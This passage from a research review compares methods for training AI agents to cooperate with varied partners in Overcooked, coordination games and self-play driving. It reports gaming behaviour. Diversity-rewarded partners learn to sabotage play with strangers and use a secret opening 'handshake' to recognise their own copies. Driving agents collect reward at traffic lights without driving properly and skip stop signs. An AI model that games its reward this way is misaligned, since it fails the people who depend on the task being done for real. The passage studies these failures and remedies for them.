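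The comparison with other methods is less reliable. Kang and colleagues tuned state blocking separately for each kitchen but kept E3T's ε at 0.3 in all of them, including the one where Yan and colleagues had set it to zero. CEC also scored well below Fictitious Co-Play in their tests, whereas Jha and colleagues found the reverse. In Yan and colleagues' own tests, E3T agents from separate runs worked together better than those of any other method. Implementation details evidently affect these scores a great deal.

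Forty people then played with agents from seven methods. State blocking scored highest in all five kitchens, had the fewest collisions per delivery and got the best ratings for teamwork. It averaged 2.9 deliveries per game, compared with 2.6 for E3T and 1.4 for Fictitious Co-Play, so its lead over E3T was much smaller than in the table. E3T did much worse than Fictitious Co-Play with trained strangers but much better with people. A trained stranger plays well but relies on its partner following a particular routine, while a person is often slow and inconsistent, which is closer to what E3T's agents trained with. Scores with other programs are therefore a poor guide to how useful random actions are for working with people.

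### Partners written as code

*PopGen* uses a language model to create its unusual partners. The model writes many short descriptions of possible players, such as a cook who specialises in putting onions in pots. It then selects those that are realistic, relevant to the game and specific, and writes a program for each. A second model checks recordings of each program's play against its description. If they don't match, another model suggests corrections and the first model revises the program.

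The finished programs behaved as described in 66% of recordings, compared with 43% when the language model instead wrote a reward for each description and a network trained on it. Agents trained with the programs also scored higher with new partners in all four test games.

The test partners were hand-written programs with distinct habits, and the language models had no access to them. The table gives each method's average score with the partner it did worst with. In the meeting game, two agents must choose the same landmark out of four. In foraging, they must pick up food together, and in hunting they can catch rabbits alone or larger prey together. "Self-play partners" means that the agent trained with several fully trained self-play agents.

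| Training partners | Meeting | Foraging | Hunting | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 1.41 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 31.2 |
| Self-play partners | 0 | 0.71 | 1.04 | 0 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 0 |
| MEP | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 2.3 |
| CoMeDi | 1.40 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 11.2 |

The agents scored zero in Overcooked because they had never learned to fetch onions. Nearly all the self-play partners they trained with had learned to do it, as had those partners' earlier checkpoints. When the agents met a partner that didn't fetch onions, the pair made no soup. The partners in Fictitious Co-Play differed in skill but did the same job. PopGen's agent split its work almost evenly among fetching onions, starting the pot, collecting soup and serving it, and changed jobs to suit its partner.

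Fictitious Co-Play doesn't always lead to this failure. Strouse and colleagues' agents did well even with untrained partners, so they must have learned to do nearly every job.

PopGen's result in Overcooked is also less secure than its average suggests. The standard deviation over five runs was 44.6, larger than the average, so some runs probably did very badly with their worst partner. With only one or two distinct behaviours, every agent scored close to zero with at least one test partner. The test partners, like the training partners, were programs with fixed behaviour, and no people took part. PopGen is good evidence that agents need practice with partners who take on different jobs, but not that a language model's idea of an unusual person is accurate.

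### Partners that learn to sabotage

State blocking and PopGen both specify how a partner should be unusual. Other methods reward partners for being incompatible with one another and let training determine how they differ. The reward is meant to produce partners with different habits, which should work badly together, but a partner can also earn it by failing on purpose with strangers.

Suppose a population already contains one cook, and training rewards a new cook for its score with a copy of itself minus its score with the first cook. In a made-up example, a new cook with different habits delivers 10 soups with its copy and 4 with the first cook, so its reward is 6. Another new cook has the same habits as the first cook but stops working whenever its partner isn't its copy. It delivers 10 soups with its copy and none with the first cook, so its reward is 10. Training will favour the cook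 that stops working, although it adds no new way of cooking.

A partner that cooperates with its own copy but sabotages other players needs a way to recognise the copy. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), which introduced CoMeDi, calls the solution a "handshake". The partner makes a particular move at the start of the game, then cooperates if the other player makes the same move and sabotages the game if not. An agent that trains with such partners may learn their handshakes, which no person uses, or learn that nothing it does will help. Neither prepares it for a person who is confused or careless but still wants to complete the task.

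CoMeDi's remedy is mixed play. Some training games start with a mixture of moves made with the partner's own copy and with a stranger. The partner then has to finish the game well with its copy. It can no longer treat an unfamiliar situation as proof that it is playing with a stranger, so sabotage may reduce its reward.

This seems to help but doesn't fully solve the problem. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that an earlier remedy based on the same principle failed to prevent sabotage in its test games. Its own method instead requires every partner to be rational, meaning that the partner's policy must be the best response to some possible teammate. Each partner trains only to maximise the shared reward, while separate agents learn to play with it in ways that steer it towards unusual behaviour. The partner is never rewarded for failing,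 so any unusual behaviour has to come from trying to cooperate with unusual teammates.

Another remedy is to search for difficult partners only among those that a generative model of play can produce, which excludes many forms of sabotage. How well this works depends on the model's training data. If the data has no examples of people hesitating, for instance, the search may not find partners that hesitate. Charakorn and colleagues address a similar problem by training new partners to copy the old ones' specialities but not their dependence on particular teammates.

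Rewarding difference can also fail without sabotage. Zhang and colleagues found that two of MEP's eight partners behaved almost identically in one kitchen, although MEP rewards variety across the whole population. A population can have high average diversity and still contain such duplicates, so it helps to check the most similar pair as well.

### Randomised driving styles

Driving agents need similar preparation, because they have to share the road with cautious, impatient and inattentive people. Each driver has a separate destination, so driving isn't fully cooperative, but nobody gains from a crash. Researchers have recently trained driving agents by self-play in simulated traffic, where each car has its own randomly chosen driving style.

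In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), every car draws ten random numbers at the start of each episode. Some describe its goal, and others set the weight given to collisions, comfort, staying on the road or keeping to the centre of its lane. These numbers change the car's reward, and its network receives them as input. One network can therefore learn to drive in many styles, and researchers can later fix the numbers to get a particular kind of driver.

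The random choice lasts for a whole episode, unlike in E3T, where it lasts for a single step. A car that gives little weight to comfort will brake and turn sharply throughout the drive, so other cars have time to detect this and adapt. This is closer to how human drivers differ, though it leaves out sudden lapses of attention.

*CounterPlay* (2026) uses such styles to improve an agent after its main training. It rewinds the simulation and reruns it with the car set to be more cautious or more aggressive, while the other cars keep their own styles and react. This shows whether a different style would have avoided the problem.

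Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, confirmed that changing the rewards produces the intended variety of driving. But their agents did worse on two standard driving tests than Gigaflow, the earlier self-play system their work followed. The researchers traced the gap to specific faults in which the agents collected reward at traffic lights without driving properly and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. Human drivers expect others to stop, but varying the agents' driving styles doesn't teach them to do so if no style is rewarded for it.

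Training alongside other learning cars doesn't always help either. *DriveZero* (2026) compared an agent that trained as the only learning car with versions in which the same network also drove up to ten others. The self-play versions trained for twice as many updates but had no consistent advantage across six tests. These versions didn't vary the other cars' styles in the way described above, so the result doesn't show whether random styles help.

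The most direct evidence about human drivers comes from recordings. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) trained self-play agents with a method called NOMAD, then tested them among cars that followed the recorded paths of real drivers and, in another test, with agents from separate training runs. NOMAD's improvements held up in both tests, so they didn't depend on habits the agents shared only with their training partners.

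However, a recorded driver can't react. If the agent pulls out in front of one, the recorded car keeps going, although a real person might brake, swerve or speed up in annoyance. Recordings can test whether an agent copes with the paths people drive, but not how well people would cope with its driving. The racing agent described earlier, which trained against its past versions and 20 fixed policies, raises the same question, because a human rival would react to its moves and might learn to exploit them.

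Researchers can also check directly whether self-play traffic resembles human driving. *TerraZero* (2026) trains without any human data and is scored on how closely its cars match the statistics of real driving in Waymo's recordings. It compares its results with those of methods that penalise self-play agents for straying from a model of human driving, much as Diplodocus penalised departures from human play in Diplomacy. Those methods need recordings, but the penalty pushes their agents to drive as people do. Randomising driving styles adds no such pressure, so a designer who relies on it should measure whether the resulting styles include those of the drivers the car will meet.
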